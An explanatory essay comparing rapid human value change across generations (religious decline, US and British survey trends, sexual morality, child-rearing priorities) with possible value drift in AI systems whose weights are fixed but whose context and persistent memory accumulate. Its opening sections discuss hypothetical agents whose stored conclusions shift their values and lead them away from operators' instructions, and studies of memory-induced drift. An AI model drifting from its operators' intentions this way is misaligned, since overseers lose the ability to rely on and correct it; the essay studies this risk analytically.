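# Rapid value change between human generations under a nearly constant genome, and what it implies for AI systems with fixed weights

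## What is being compared when human generations are set beside AI systems?

In many countries, people hold different views on religion, sex and family life from those their grandparents held at the same age, although the genes they inherited are nearly the same. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually stays unchanged once its developer has trained and released it, so the developer can test it and expect the same model to be running months later. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, see the human case as a warning that an AI system's values might still change through what it reads and stores.

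### Values, attitudes and beliefs

A *value* is a lasting standard by which a person or system ranks outcomes or conduct. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of one particular thing. A *belief*, in the narrow sense used here, is a view about what the facts are.

Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) describes a child who realises that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. (LLM stands for large language model, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) The child has a new belief about meat and a new attitude against eating it, but may hold the same value as before, something like "animals should not suffer", which the child had never connected with dinner. If asked before and after whether eating meat is all right, the child would give opposite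 answers, but those answers alone would not show whether the value had changed.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a widely used theory of ten basic personal values, including tradition, security and self-direction. Schwartz (2022) holds that values apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions or objects. People also rank their values, so their values can change by being reordered. Someone may care about both tradition and independence all their life and come to put independence first. Schwartz classes values as a kind of belief bound up with feeling, so the distinction between values and factual beliefs is partly a matter of convention. It is still worth keeping because new information can directly correct a factual belief but not a ranking of what matters.

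Most of the evidence on human value change comes from surveys, which rarely measure values directly. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) notes that researchers usually rely on sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work, and criticizes the resulting picture as piecemeal. A large swing in answers about divorce, for example, is good evidence that an attitude has changed but weaker evidence that a value has.

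### Genomes, weights and what surrounds them

A *cohort* is a group of people born in the same period and followed over time. Researchers can compare people born in the 1950s with people born in the 1990s at the same age. The *genome* is the full set of genetic material a person inherits. No two people have exactly the same genome, though identical twins come close, so the claim that "the human genome" has barely changed is about populations. It means that the gene variants in a population, and how common each one is, are much the same as they were two or three generations ago.

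In an AI system, the inherited base is the *weights*, the numbers in a neural network that training sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, which training adjusts repeatedly on examples. Weights are fixed, or frozen, when they no longer change in use. The model then computes each answer from its weights and the input it has received.

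That input is the *context*: the text and other material a model has available when it produces an answer, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and documents or search results. Context has a size limit, and by default it disappears when the session ends. *Persistent memory* is information that an AI system stores in one session and reads in later ones. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, a September 2025 announcement, describes a simple version in which Claude models can create, read, update and delete files in a directory that outlasts the conversation. The model writes a note, ordinary software saves it, and the note is added to the context in a later session. The weights are the same in both sessions, but the later input includes text that an earlier run of the same model wrote.

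Some writers use "memory" more broadly. Herd counts three kinds: managing the context, retrieving stored text, and fine-tuning (further training on new material). Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any argument about systems with fixed weights doesn't apply to it.

Persistent memory matters most for *AI agents*, systems that pursue goals over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings with little human oversight. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed long-term memory that concerned him. By November 2026, *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted memories, described persistent memory as a standard component of agents in commercial use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes the same shift over a longer period. Developers at first attributed a system's abilities almost entirely to its weights, so they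 improved it by modifying or replacing the model. They have since moved some of the work into structures outside the model.

Bengio and colleagues define *alignment* as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that fit people's intentions, values or norms. Depending on the setting, those people may be the developers, the users or a whole society. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Much like survey researchers, AI researchers thus observe conduct or answers and have to infer the values behind them.

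*Value drift* is a lasting change in the values a person, society or AI system acts on, whether or not anyone intended or endorses it. The literature on agents uses similar terms that are easy to confuse with it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" to mean that an agent's stored knowledge gradually departs from the truth, and "goal drift" to mean that its behaviour moves away from its original instructions because biases have built up in its memory. For example, an agent that stores a wrong address has memory drift, but its values may be unchanged.

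### The argument in four steps

With these terms the comparison becomes an argument:

1. Human values changed greatly within a few generations.
2. The human genome hardly changed over the same period.
3. So a fixed inherited base does not fix values.
4. So fixed weights may not fix an AI system's values once it has context and memory.

Showing that values changed between generations requires surveys that ask comparable samples the same questions over decades and record birth years. Without these, researchers can't separate differences between cohorts from the effects of aging. It also requires some reason to think that people's standards changed, and not only their factual beliefs or their willingness to admit to unpopular views. Showing that the genome stayed nearly constant requires estimating how much the relevant gene variants could have changed in frequency in so short a time, for instance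 because religious people had more children, and comparing that estimate with the size and direction of the change in values.

The third step follows almost deductively from those two premises. Suppose that a population's values V depend on its genome G and its environment E, so that V = f(G, E). If two cohorts have the same G and different V, then E made the difference, and G alone does not determine V. This result is modest because it doesn't establish how far values can change. Biologists call the range of outcomes that one genotype produces across different environments its *norm of reaction*, and observing two points in that range doesn't show where it ends. A fixed genome might allow large changes in churchgoing and still prevent a society from becoming indifferent to its own children.

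People who accept the historical record disagree about this. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz recounts an exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, who studies AI risk. Grace held that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as caring about happiness, has changed little, perhaps because humans are a particular kind of animal. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how plastic humans are.

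The last step is an analogy. One can write an AI system's conduct as B = g(W, C), where W is the weights and C is the context, including anything added from memory. No one disputes that conduct depends on C, since the same model writes a poem or repairs a program depending on the request. The dispute is over whether a change in C can give the system a different *lasting standard*, one that carries over to unrelated tasks and later sessions. Facts about f, the function for human beings, cannot settle this, because g is a different function, and the weights may not play the same part in it that the genome plays in f. According to *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay from the alignment community, the genome hard-codes only fairly simple mental machinery, and values develop from it. If so, that would explain why a fixed genome leaves values open, but it is much less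 clear that fixed weights would do the same, because they already contain dispositions learned in training.

The analogy gives a reason to look for value change in AI systems with fixed weights, but the evidence has to come from experiments that hold the weights fixed, let context or memory build up, and then test the system on matters unrelated to the stored material. In a study of roughly this kind, *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that stored preferences such as impatience or cost-consciousness shifted the actions of all eight models they tested in situations where the preferences did not apply, although misapplying a preference about cost is still some way short of acquiring a new value.

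### Where the argument comes from

The oldest comparison is between evolution and AI training. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet the people it produced want sex and use contraception. Writers on AI safety take this as a sign that a training process aimed at one goal can produce a system that pursues another. In that comparison, natural selection corresponds to training and a human being to the trained model, and the fault is already present when training ends. The four-step argument instead matches the genome with the weights, and culture with context and memory. A reader can accept either pairing and reject the other. Quintin Pope has challenged inferences from human evolution more generally. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that culture suddenly let humans accumulate a vast amount of learning that had previously been lost when each individual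 died, and that AI development has no comparable untapped source of progress. Pope is disputing the prediction of a sudden leap in capability, but the argument also shows how much conclusions drawn from human evolution depend on which parts of it are matched with which parts of AI development.

Hanson's *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, from spring 2023, makes the historical argument from three assumptions: humans are culturally very plastic, cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly track economic and technical change, and those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and will in that sense be "unaligned" even if nobody builds advanced AI. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies this argument to human-level AIs and emulated brains. Because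 they would be made in our image, they would take their norms from their culture as we do, and Hanson sees no reason to expect very different natural rates of drift in them. However, this argument is about societies of humanlike minds, which differ from a single model with fixed weights and a folder of notes.

Concern about the ideas an AI picks up in use predates today's agents. In *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo raised the possibility that an AI's objective might depend on the memes it hosts, which are ideas that spread by copying from mind to mind. The objective could then change as the system met new ideas after deployment. In a 2025 essay, Herd tied the worry to memory, using the example of an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. If the agent concluded that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and stored that conclusion,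 its core values would apply very differently, though strictly it would only have acquired a belief, as the vegetarian child did. A month later, in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen described how a disposition that is rare at first might become common through long-term memory, and called the risk "currently speculative".

No published work appears to set out all four steps together. Herd states the last step, but supports it with individuals who changed their minds, not with generations. Hanson discusses the cultural history and makes the comparison with AI, but does not include a premise about genomes or weights. The closest match to the first three steps is a reader's comment on Hanson's *On Evolved Values*, which says that human culture has varied much more widely than the underlying genetics. The four-step argument is a reconstruction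 from these sources, so an objection to it does not necessarily apply to any one of these writers.

### Can change, will change, will do harm

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims that need different support. One is that values *can* change on a fixed base. A single well-documented case is enough to show that this is possible for the kind of system it involves, so the human record can show it for humans.

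A forecast that values will change needs a cause that keeps operating and some idea of its speed. Hanson offers economic growth as the driver, and a commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* reasons that drift should affect free AIs as it affects humans, only faster. That argument depends on the AIs being free. Developers can inspect an agent's memory or wipe it, and Mallen points out that they can nearly always return the AI to its initial state, which nobody can do to a human generation. Whether AI systems drift will depend partly on what their operators allow to accumulate.

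Predicting that the change will be *harmful* requires a standard to judge it by, which the change itself does not supply. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the prediction that future values will differ from ours from the claim that we would reject them after full reflection. If someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he had come to agree, then abolition was a gain by his own standards. Hanson denies that such reasoning has driven much of the change, which, as Carlsmith notes, makes the prospect worse from our point of view. Our being glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us does not help show that the change was good, since almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values.

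Hanson nevertheless recommends accepting changes in digital minds that are similar in style and degree to those human descendants would have gone through anyway. Herd thinks an agent that reflects on its values might end up either better or worse aligned. In practice, people usually judge an AI system against the intentions of its developers or users, a standard no human generation has had to meet. One cohort may regret a fall in churchgoing that the next welcomes, but an agent that departs from its operator's legitimate instructions has gone wrong by its operator's standard.

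## How fast does religion decline from one generation to the next?

In countries where religion is declining, each generation tends to be somewhat less religious than the one before it, and the whole decline may take 200 to 250 years. That estimate is based on a model called the *secular transition*, which the British social scientist David Voas proposed by analogy with the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates. Hackett (2025) explains in *How religion declines around the world* that in both transitions, countries seem to start at different times, follow a similar course and rarely turn back.

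Researchers had tested the model mainly in Western countries. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the rest of the world and divided the decline into three steps. People first attend worship less often, then religion becomes less important in their lives, and finally they stop identifying with any religion. The proposed reason for this order is that weekly worship takes time and effort, while calling oneself a Catholic takes almost none. The steps normally unfold across generations, not within one person's life, as each generation gives its children a weaker religious upbringing.

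### Three stages in 111 countries

The main data are surveys that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran in 111 countries between 2008 and 2023. Stolz and colleagues used them to compare adults under 40 with adults aged 40 and over on three yes-or-no measures: whether they attend services weekly, call religion very important in their lives, and identify with a religion. In East Asia, where weekly communal worship is less common, visits to a temple, shrine or church counted as attendance. The researchers also combined the three national percentages into one secularity score for each country.

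In highly religious countries, adults under 40 differ from older adults mainly in attendance. In Senegal, 78% of older adults attend worship weekly, compared with about 64% of younger adults, but almost all adults of any age identify as Muslim and call religion very important. In the most secular countries, the age groups differ mainly in affiliation. In Denmark, 79% of older adults have a religious affiliation, compared with about 53% of those under 40, while attendance and importance are low at every age. Measuring only affiliation would therefore miss the generational difference in Senegal, and measuring only attendance would miss most of it in Denmark. In moderately religious countries, including the United States, the age groups differ in attendance, affiliation and how important they consider religion.

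To compare the measures, Stolz and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each. Leaving out control variables, such as government support for religion, it has the form

share = 1 / (1 + e^(a(s − m)))

where *s* is the country's secularity score, *a* sets the steepness, and *m* is the midpoint, the score at which half of an age group still attends, cares or belongs. For adults under 40 the midpoints were −0.53 for attendance, −0.15 for importance and 0.81 for belonging. For older adults they were −0.37, 0.01 and 1.01. On each measure, then, the younger group reaches the halfway mark at a lower level of national secularity, by between 0.16 and 0.20 on this scale. The distance from the attendance midpoint to the belonging midpoint is about seven or eight times as large. The difference between younger and older adults in one country is thus small compared with the distance between the early and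 late stages.

The order of the three steps partly depends on which questions were chosen. Attending weekly is a stricter criterion than naming a religion, so attendance would fall below half sooner even if both had begun to decline at the same time. Other cut-offs for attendance and importance gave similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. European history is better evidence for the order, since attendance there began to drop in the 19th century and affiliation only in the 1960s. Repeating the analysis for 58 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and European Values Study produced the same order and similar age gaps.

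Importance is the measure most directly related to values, because it records how much religion matters to a person. People can stop attending services for many reasons, and belonging may be little more than a label. Denmark's 26-point gap is therefore weaker evidence of a recent change in values than its size suggests.

### From an age gap to a trend

Senegal's gap comes from comparing people of different ages at one time, when people who differ in age also belong to different birth cohorts. The gap could mean that later cohorts are less religious, or that people become more devout as they grow older. In the second case, today's young Senegalese will attend services as often at 60 as their parents do now, and the country will not have changed.

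Stolz and colleagues reply that aging could produce their results only if its effects varied oddly between countries, raising attendance in very religious countries, all three measures in moderately religious ones, and mostly affiliation in very secular ones. This is a good argument against an aging effect that is the same everywhere, but it is indirect, and they acknowledge that the evidence for real cohort differences is stronger in Western countries than elsewhere.

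Repeated surveys give more direct evidence, because they allow a comparison of people who were the same age at different dates. Smith (2025), in *Religion Holds Steady in America*, reports that 74% of Americans aged 18 to 24 identified with a religion in 2007, 63% in 2014 and 56% in 2023–24. Aging cannot account for an 18-point fall among people of the same age. Pew did switch from telephone interviews to mainly online and paper questionnaires before the last of these surveys, which complicates the comparison, although religious identity is among the questions that suffer least from the switch. Surveys that followed American cohorts over time also found that people in all of them became less religious as they aged, the opposite of what the aging explanation needs. (How much of the national decline came from such individual change, and how much from the replacement of older cohorts, is a separate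 question.)

Repeated surveys are much scarcer for the world as a whole. Stolz and colleagues found 17 countries, outside the eastern post-communist group, that the World and European Values Surveys had covered at least five times between 1981 and 2022. Forty years is a small part of a process that may last more than 200 years, so they assumed that every country moves along the same curve at the same speed. They placed each country on the curve according to how religious it was, then estimated the speed that made the short national trends fit together best. This is like working out how people grow from birth to adulthood by observing children of different ages for two or three years each.

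The estimate was nearly 250 years, somewhat longer than the roughly 200 that Voas had inferred from European countries. Argentina and Australia fitted the curve almost perfectly, but South Africa became more religious on all three measures. Of the three measures, changes in belonging fitted the curve least well. Stolz and colleagues urge caution because the pace may not be constant and because wars, state policy or nationalist movements could interrupt a transition. The 250-year figure also depends on the model being right, since nobody has observed a country over the full course with surveys of this kind.

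If a generation is a little under 30 years, a decline lasting 200 to 250 years spans about seven to nine generations. On average, less than a third of it would occur between grandparents and their grandchildren. But an S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so a single measure can fall much faster than this average. According to Hackett, between 2010 and 2020 the religiously affiliated share of the population fell by 17 percentage points in both Australia and Chile, 16 in Uruguay and 13 in the United States, and by at least 5 in a total of 35 countries. The claim that people's religious commitments changed greatly "within a few generations" is therefore well supported for particular measures in particular countries, but too strong as a description of religion everywhere.

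### Countries that do not fit

The eastern post-communist countries, with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, are the largest group of exceptions. In Russia, Serbia, Georgia and Tajikistan, for example, the differences between age groups are small, and in some countries the young are more religious than the old. Stolz and colleagues suggest that communist governments pushed religion below its natural level and that nationalist religious revivals followed the Soviet collapse. Poland, Lithuania, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were also communist but had no comparable revival, and they fit the model fairly well. The explanation is plausible, but Stolz and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results.

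In Israel, younger adults are about as religious as older ones, for a different reason. Many older Israelis are secular Jews who migrated from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of younger Israelis were born to Orthodox and ultra-Orthodox parents, who have more children than secular Jews do. Migration and differences in birth rates can therefore change a population's average religiosity, or keep it steady, even if every family passes on its religion unchanged. Worldwide, the most religious countries tend to have the highest birth rates, so the world's population could become more religious for some decades while many countries become less so.

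Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali have very small or reversed age gaps. Under the model, these countries have not yet entered the transition. That may be true, but the model is hard to refute if a missing gap can mean either that the transition has not begun, as in Mali, or that a revival has masked it, as in Russia. If the model is right, attendance will fall first when religion does begin to decline in these countries. No African country has yet reached the middle of the sequence, and traditionally Muslim countries show only its first two steps, so the full course is clearest in countries with a Christian background. In South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam and the United States, the model underestimates how much more secular young adults are than their elders.

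### The American plateau

After decades of decline, religion in the United States has been roughly stable since 2020. Smith reports that 84% of the oldest adults identified with a religion in 2020 and 83% in 2025. Among those born from 1995 to 2002, the youngest adults Pew could follow over the whole period, the shares were 57% and 55%. Smith, Rotolo and Cooperman's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (2026), also from Pew, found no clear evidence that any cohort it could follow had become more religious in recent years. Nationally, 70% of adults now identify with a religion, compared with 71% in 2020.

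PRRI, a nonprofit that studies religion in American public life, found much the same when it surveyed 40,000 adults in 2025 for its annual census of religion (PRRI 2026). The religiously unaffiliated made up 28% of adults in both 2024 and 2025, and weekly attendance stayed at 26%, down from 31% in 2013. But the unaffiliated share of women aged 18 to 29 kept rising, from 29% in 2013 to 40% in 2024 and 43% in 2025.

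The plateau has not closed the gap between cohorts. In 2025, 59% of the oldest Americans prayed daily, against 30% of those born from 1995 to 2002. As the older group dies, the national average should start to fall again, unless people become more religious as they age or new cohorts enter adulthood with much higher levels of religion than the last few. The very youngest adults are the reason some people think this may be happening. Mbah, in *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?*, gives the latest Pew figures:

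| | Attend at least monthly | Pray daily | Religion very important | Identify with a religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 2004–2008 | 41% | 34% | 36% | 59% |
| Born 2000–2003 | 27% | 26% | 27% | 50% |
| All adults | 33% | 47% | 44% | 70% |

People born from 2004 to 2008 have higher attendance than any cohort born between the 1960s and the 1990s, but they are well below the average for all adults on the other three measures. Earlier cohorts also started out relatively observant. Smith notes that in 2007, 52% of the youngest adults attended at least monthly, compared with 49% of slightly older ones, but by 2014 their attendance had fallen significantly below that of the slightly older group. The youngest adults in 2014 were 5 points more likely to attend monthly than slightly older adults, but a decade later they were 3 points less likely. One probable reason is that more than half of Americans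 aged 18 to 24 live with their parents and may keep the family's habits until they leave.

The present case differs in that, among the youngest adults, more men than women attend at least monthly (47% versus 35%), a reversal that Pew had not seen before in its surveys. PRRI found no rise in weekly attendance among people aged 18 to 29, but that age band combines the observant youngest group with the unusually secular one just above it, so an increase confined to those under 23 might not show up. Surveys over the next several years should show whether this cohort keeps attending as its members leave home.

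### The disputed revival in Britain

The claim of a revival was stronger in Britain. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on surveys by the polling company YouGov. It reported that monthly churchgoing had risen from 8% of adults in 2018 to 12% in 2024, and from 4% to 16% among those aged 18 to 24 (The Week, *The UK's supposed Christian revival*). YouGov later re-examined the 2024 data and found fraudulent respondents, concentrated in the groups the report had emphasised. They had got through partly because staff had not applied some anti-fraud checks properly. The Bible Society retracted the report in March 2026, and YouGov promised to run the survey again.

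YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take part, often for payment. Surveys that select people at random had already produced different results. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* cites the Labour Force Survey, in which the share of adults in Great Britain who identify as Christian fell from 54% in early 2018 to 44% in summer 2025. Among those aged 18 to 34, it fell from 37% to 28%. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that 4% of adults under 35 in the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey attend a Christian service weekly, about the same as in 2017. Young people who identify as Christian are somewhat more likely than older Christians to attend monthly, but this was already true before the pandemic, and only a quarter of people under 35 now identify as Christian.

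Weekly attendance at Christian services changed most among people aged 70 and over, falling from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2025. The gap between them and the youngest adults shrank from 13 points to 5 without any revival among the young, so a congregation may look younger only because it has lost older members.

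## How far have moral attitudes and family norms moved?

The decline of religion in a country may take more than 200 years, but some moral attitudes have almost completely reversed within a lifetime. When Gallup, a US polling organisation, first asked Americans in 1958 whether they approved of marriage between Black and white people, 4% did. By 2021, 94% did, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). Other attitudes hardly changed over the same decades, and a few that had changed a lot have recently started to move back.

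### Marriage and sex in US surveys

Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* gives the recent wording of the question as "Do you approve or disapprove of marriage between blacks and whites?" In 1968, a year after the Supreme Court made such marriages legal throughout the country, 20% approved. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997, about thirty years after the ruling. Between 1991 and 2021, approval rose from 27% to 91% among people aged 50 and over, and from 33% to 93% in the South.

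Support for interracial marriage starts higher when surveys ask about the law instead of personal approval. HumanProgress' *Declining racist attitudes* reports that 38% of white Americans opposed laws against intermarriage in 1963, but only 17% of white adults told Gallup in 1968 that they approved of such marriages. Some people apparently thought the state should allow marriages they disliked, so a trend in legal tolerance is not the same as a trend in moral approval.

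In the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, respondents choose one of four answers about "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex", from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) lists the share who chose "not wrong at all". It was 11% in 1973 and 13% in 1990, then rose to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021.

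Support for legal same-sex marriage rose at a similar speed, from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). NORC's *Acceptance for Gay and Lesbian People Grows in the US* reports that the share of Americans who said they would be very upset if their child were gay or lesbian fell from 64% in 1985 to 14% in 2024.

Attitudes to sex before marriage changed more slowly. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of GSS data, estimates that the share of Americans who call it always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. The share varies more by birth cohort, from more than 70% of people born in 1900 to around 10% of those born in the 2000s.

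The same survey asks about extramarital sex, which nearly everyone called wrong in the 1970s and still does. Gallup (2003) found that 93% of Americans considered affairs morally wrong, with no real change since the late 1960s. Opposition to sex between young teenagers is almost as high, though it has fallen by about 15 points since 2005. If Americans had simply become reluctant to call other people's sexual conduct wrong, their answers about affairs should have softened too.

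To explain the difference, *Sexual morality* conjectures that objections based on immediate harm may last longer than those based on religion or social convention. An affair hurts a particular person and breaks a promise, while sex between two unmarried adults need not do either. The conjecture fits the trends in these four questions, but it was proposed after those trends were seen, and the survey does not record why people think something is wrong.

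### The reversal since 2022

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen from its peak. Gallup recorded 71% in both 2022 and 2023, 69% in 2024, slightly less in 2025, and 65% in May 2026. Among Republicans, support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. It fell by six points among independents, to 67%, and stayed at 87% among Democrats. The share of people telling Gallup that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% a year later and is now 62%. Republicans' answers to that question have returned to about their 2005–2014 levels.

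Gallup questions a new sample each year, so these figures do not show whether individual Republicans changed their minds. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may instead have stopped calling themselves Republicans.

The national fall is probably real, but sampling error could account for much of it. A national poll of about 1,000 adults typically has a margin of error of up to four points. If the 2022 and 2026 polls both had margins that large, the margin for the difference between them would be nearly six points, about the size of the fall. The steady decline in the polls between them makes chance a less likely explanation.

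Changes over a single year deserve more caution. The share of people who told Gallup that affairs are wrong rose six points between 2002 and 2003, although opinion had been flat for three decades. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that in May 2026, 58% of Americans found having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable and 83% found birth control acceptable. A year earlier the figures were 67% and 90%, according to Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*. It will take another year or two of polling to see whether those falls last. Party breakdowns are even noisier. Acceptance of divorce fell 14 points among independents and rose 12 among Republicans, while the national figure moved only from 75% to 74%.

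The GSS shows a reversal on same-sex relations as well. Ghenis reports that the share of people answering "not wrong at all" fell from 62% in 2021 to 61% in 2022 and 55% in 2024, the first clear fall in over 30 years. Between 2021 and 2024 it fell by 7 points among Republicans, 5 among Democrats and 2 among independents. It fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group, with a drop from 79% to 69% among people aged 18 to 29. The decline is broader than the one Gallup found, because Gallup's figures for Democrats barely changed.

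A change in survey method might have produced some of this fall. Until 2018, GSS interviewers questioned most people face to face. In 2021, during the pandemic, NORC relied mainly on a web questionnaire, and since 2022 it has combined web, in-person and telephone answers. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that these changes may partly explain differences between the surveys since 2021 and the earlier ones. People may be more candid about sensitive subjects when no interviewer is listening. *Responding as Expected?* (Szeitl, Ságvári and Messing, 2026) compared two ways of running the European Social Survey and found different reported attitudes to gay and lesbian people, even after weighting the samples to match the population.

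The GSS has a similar problem. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers to 143 attitude questions in 2022 and 2024 with the averages from 2016 to 2018. On 70% of the questions, answers given to an interviewer were closer to the earlier averages than answers given online. Comparing 2018 with 2021, or 2021 with 2024, is therefore risky.

Comparing 2022 with 2024 is much safer, because NORC used the same design in both years. It randomly chose which people to offer an in-person interview first and which to offer the web questionnaire first. Counts in *modesequence*, a documentation page for the survey data, show that the in-person-first group made up 43% of respondents in 2022 and 46% in 2024. Even if acceptance differed by 20 points between the two groups, that shift would move the national figure by less than one point, and acceptance fell by about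 six. This calculation is approximate, because people could answer by a method other than the one NORC first offered, but a change of method is unlikely to explain most of the fall after 2022.

### What a forecast missed

Ghenis used the GSS to test whether language models can predict changes in public attitudes. In the cleanest test, Ghenis gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, six GSS figures on attitudes toward same-sex relations from 1973 to 2021. Ghenis told the model to act as a social scientist in 2021 and predict the 2024 figure. It predicted 69%, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%, but the actual figure was 54.7%.

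A straight line through the 2010 and 2021 figures gives about 67% for 2024, close to the model's answer. Assuming no change since 2021 would have halved the error. Extrapolating from the 1973 and 1990 figures would also have failed, giving about 17% for 2021, when the actual figure was 62%.

Ghenis's other main test looks more encouraging. An older model predicted 2024 answers to 16 GSS questions from a 2010 starting point with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 points for assuming no change since 2010. But the model's training data ran to September 2021, so it may have learned about much of the period it was forecasting. It also tended to underestimate large changes. For example, approval of abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, but the model predicted 46%.

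Acceptance of same-sex relations fell between 2021 and 2024 while approval of abortion kept rising, so the fall was not part of a general return to older views. Forecasters who treat "liberalisation" as one trend would have missed this difference. The long US series also do not support projecting a constant rate of value change decades ahead.

### Are countries becoming more alike?

Some social scientists expected countries to adopt more similar values as they grew richer and more connected. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in a 2024 study of 76 countries, summarised in *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024). They used World Values Survey answers from about 406,000 people between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely those averages were spread. If countries were converging, the spread would shrink over time.

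The spread between countries' answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on whether homosexuality can be justified, where it more than doubled. Answers also diverged on divorce, abortion, euthanasia, prostitution and suicide, and on the importance of obedience in children. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

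On the questions where countries diverged most, average answers became more permissive in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Countries within the same region became more alike. Most of the global divergence appeared in the earlier surveys, and it increased little in the later ones.

Hong Kong is a useful East Asian comparison because its wealth per person rose by a similar amount to Canada's between 2000 and 2020. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on teaching children hard work fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. One comparison cannot show how wealth affects values in general, but this one is evidence against the idea that growing richer moves every society towards the same values at the same speed.

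The published comparison ends in 2022. The World Values Survey's eighth wave covers 2024–2026, so the new data should help show whether other countries have had a reversal like the recent American one.

### What parents want in children

Surveys about child-rearing come closer to measuring values than questions about a particular act, because they ask people to rank qualities against one another. Some of the oldest evidence comes from Muncie, Indiana, which the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied under the name "Middletown". In 1924 they gave 141 married women a list of 15 qualities and asked which three they stressed most in bringing up children. Another team repeated the question with 333 women in 1978.

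*Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children* (Alwin, 1988) compares the results. The share of women choosing strict obedience fell from 45% to 17%, and loyalty to the church from 50% to 22%. The share choosing independence, which the survey defined as the ability to think and act for oneself, rose from 25% to 76%. The share choosing good manners fell less, from 31% to 23%.

The 1978 sample contained proportionally more women from what the Lynds called the business class, who were more likely than working-class women to choose independence in both years. If we reweight Alwin's class figures to the 1924 class mix, about 71% of the 1978 sample would have chosen independence, so the change in class mix accounts for only about 5 of the 51 points.

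In 1978 the women also said what they thought their mothers had valued about thirty years earlier. By their account, 44% of the mothers would have chosen strict obedience, almost the same share as in 1924. If they remembered correctly, most of the move away from obedience came after the Second World War. Alwin treats these answers cautiously because they may reflect grown children's biases about their parents.

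The Middletown surveys compare a town at two dates rather than following the same families across generations. *Social Change in Middletown*, by the later research team, estimates that only about one in three of the high school students surveyed in 1977 had grandparents among the students of 1924. The team emphasised how little had changed, arguing that parents and adolescents still agreed on basic values and that most of the great changes seemed peripheral. *Trends in Family Space/Time, Conflict, and Solidarity*, which follows Middletown students up to 1999, also found remarkable stability on several of the Lynds' measures of family life. The qualities mothers ranked highest could therefore change a lot without an equally large change in how families got along.

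National surveys show a similar move away from obedience, but it did not continue steadily. The share of working-class Americans putting obedience among the three most important qualities fell from 52% in 1964 to 37% in the mid-1970s, and the share in the business class fell from 44% to 22%. These figures are not fully comparable, because the 1964 survey covered only men and asked about one of their own children, while the later surveys included women and asked about children in general. Nationally, support for obedience then rose slightly, from 30% in 1973–75 to 33% in 1983–84. Alwin also found that the youngest adults valued obedience somewhat more than people a decade or two older.

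The rapid change of the mid-20th century slowed considerably in later decades, but the evidence on whether it continued depends on the question asked. Lantagne (2009), in *What Qualities Do Parents Value in Their Children?*, found that between 1986 and 2006 the value Americans placed on autonomy stopped rising and the move away from obedience slowed dramatically. *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan*, a review that also covers the United States, reports on a different question that more Americans named independence as an important quality in children in 2006 than in 1981.

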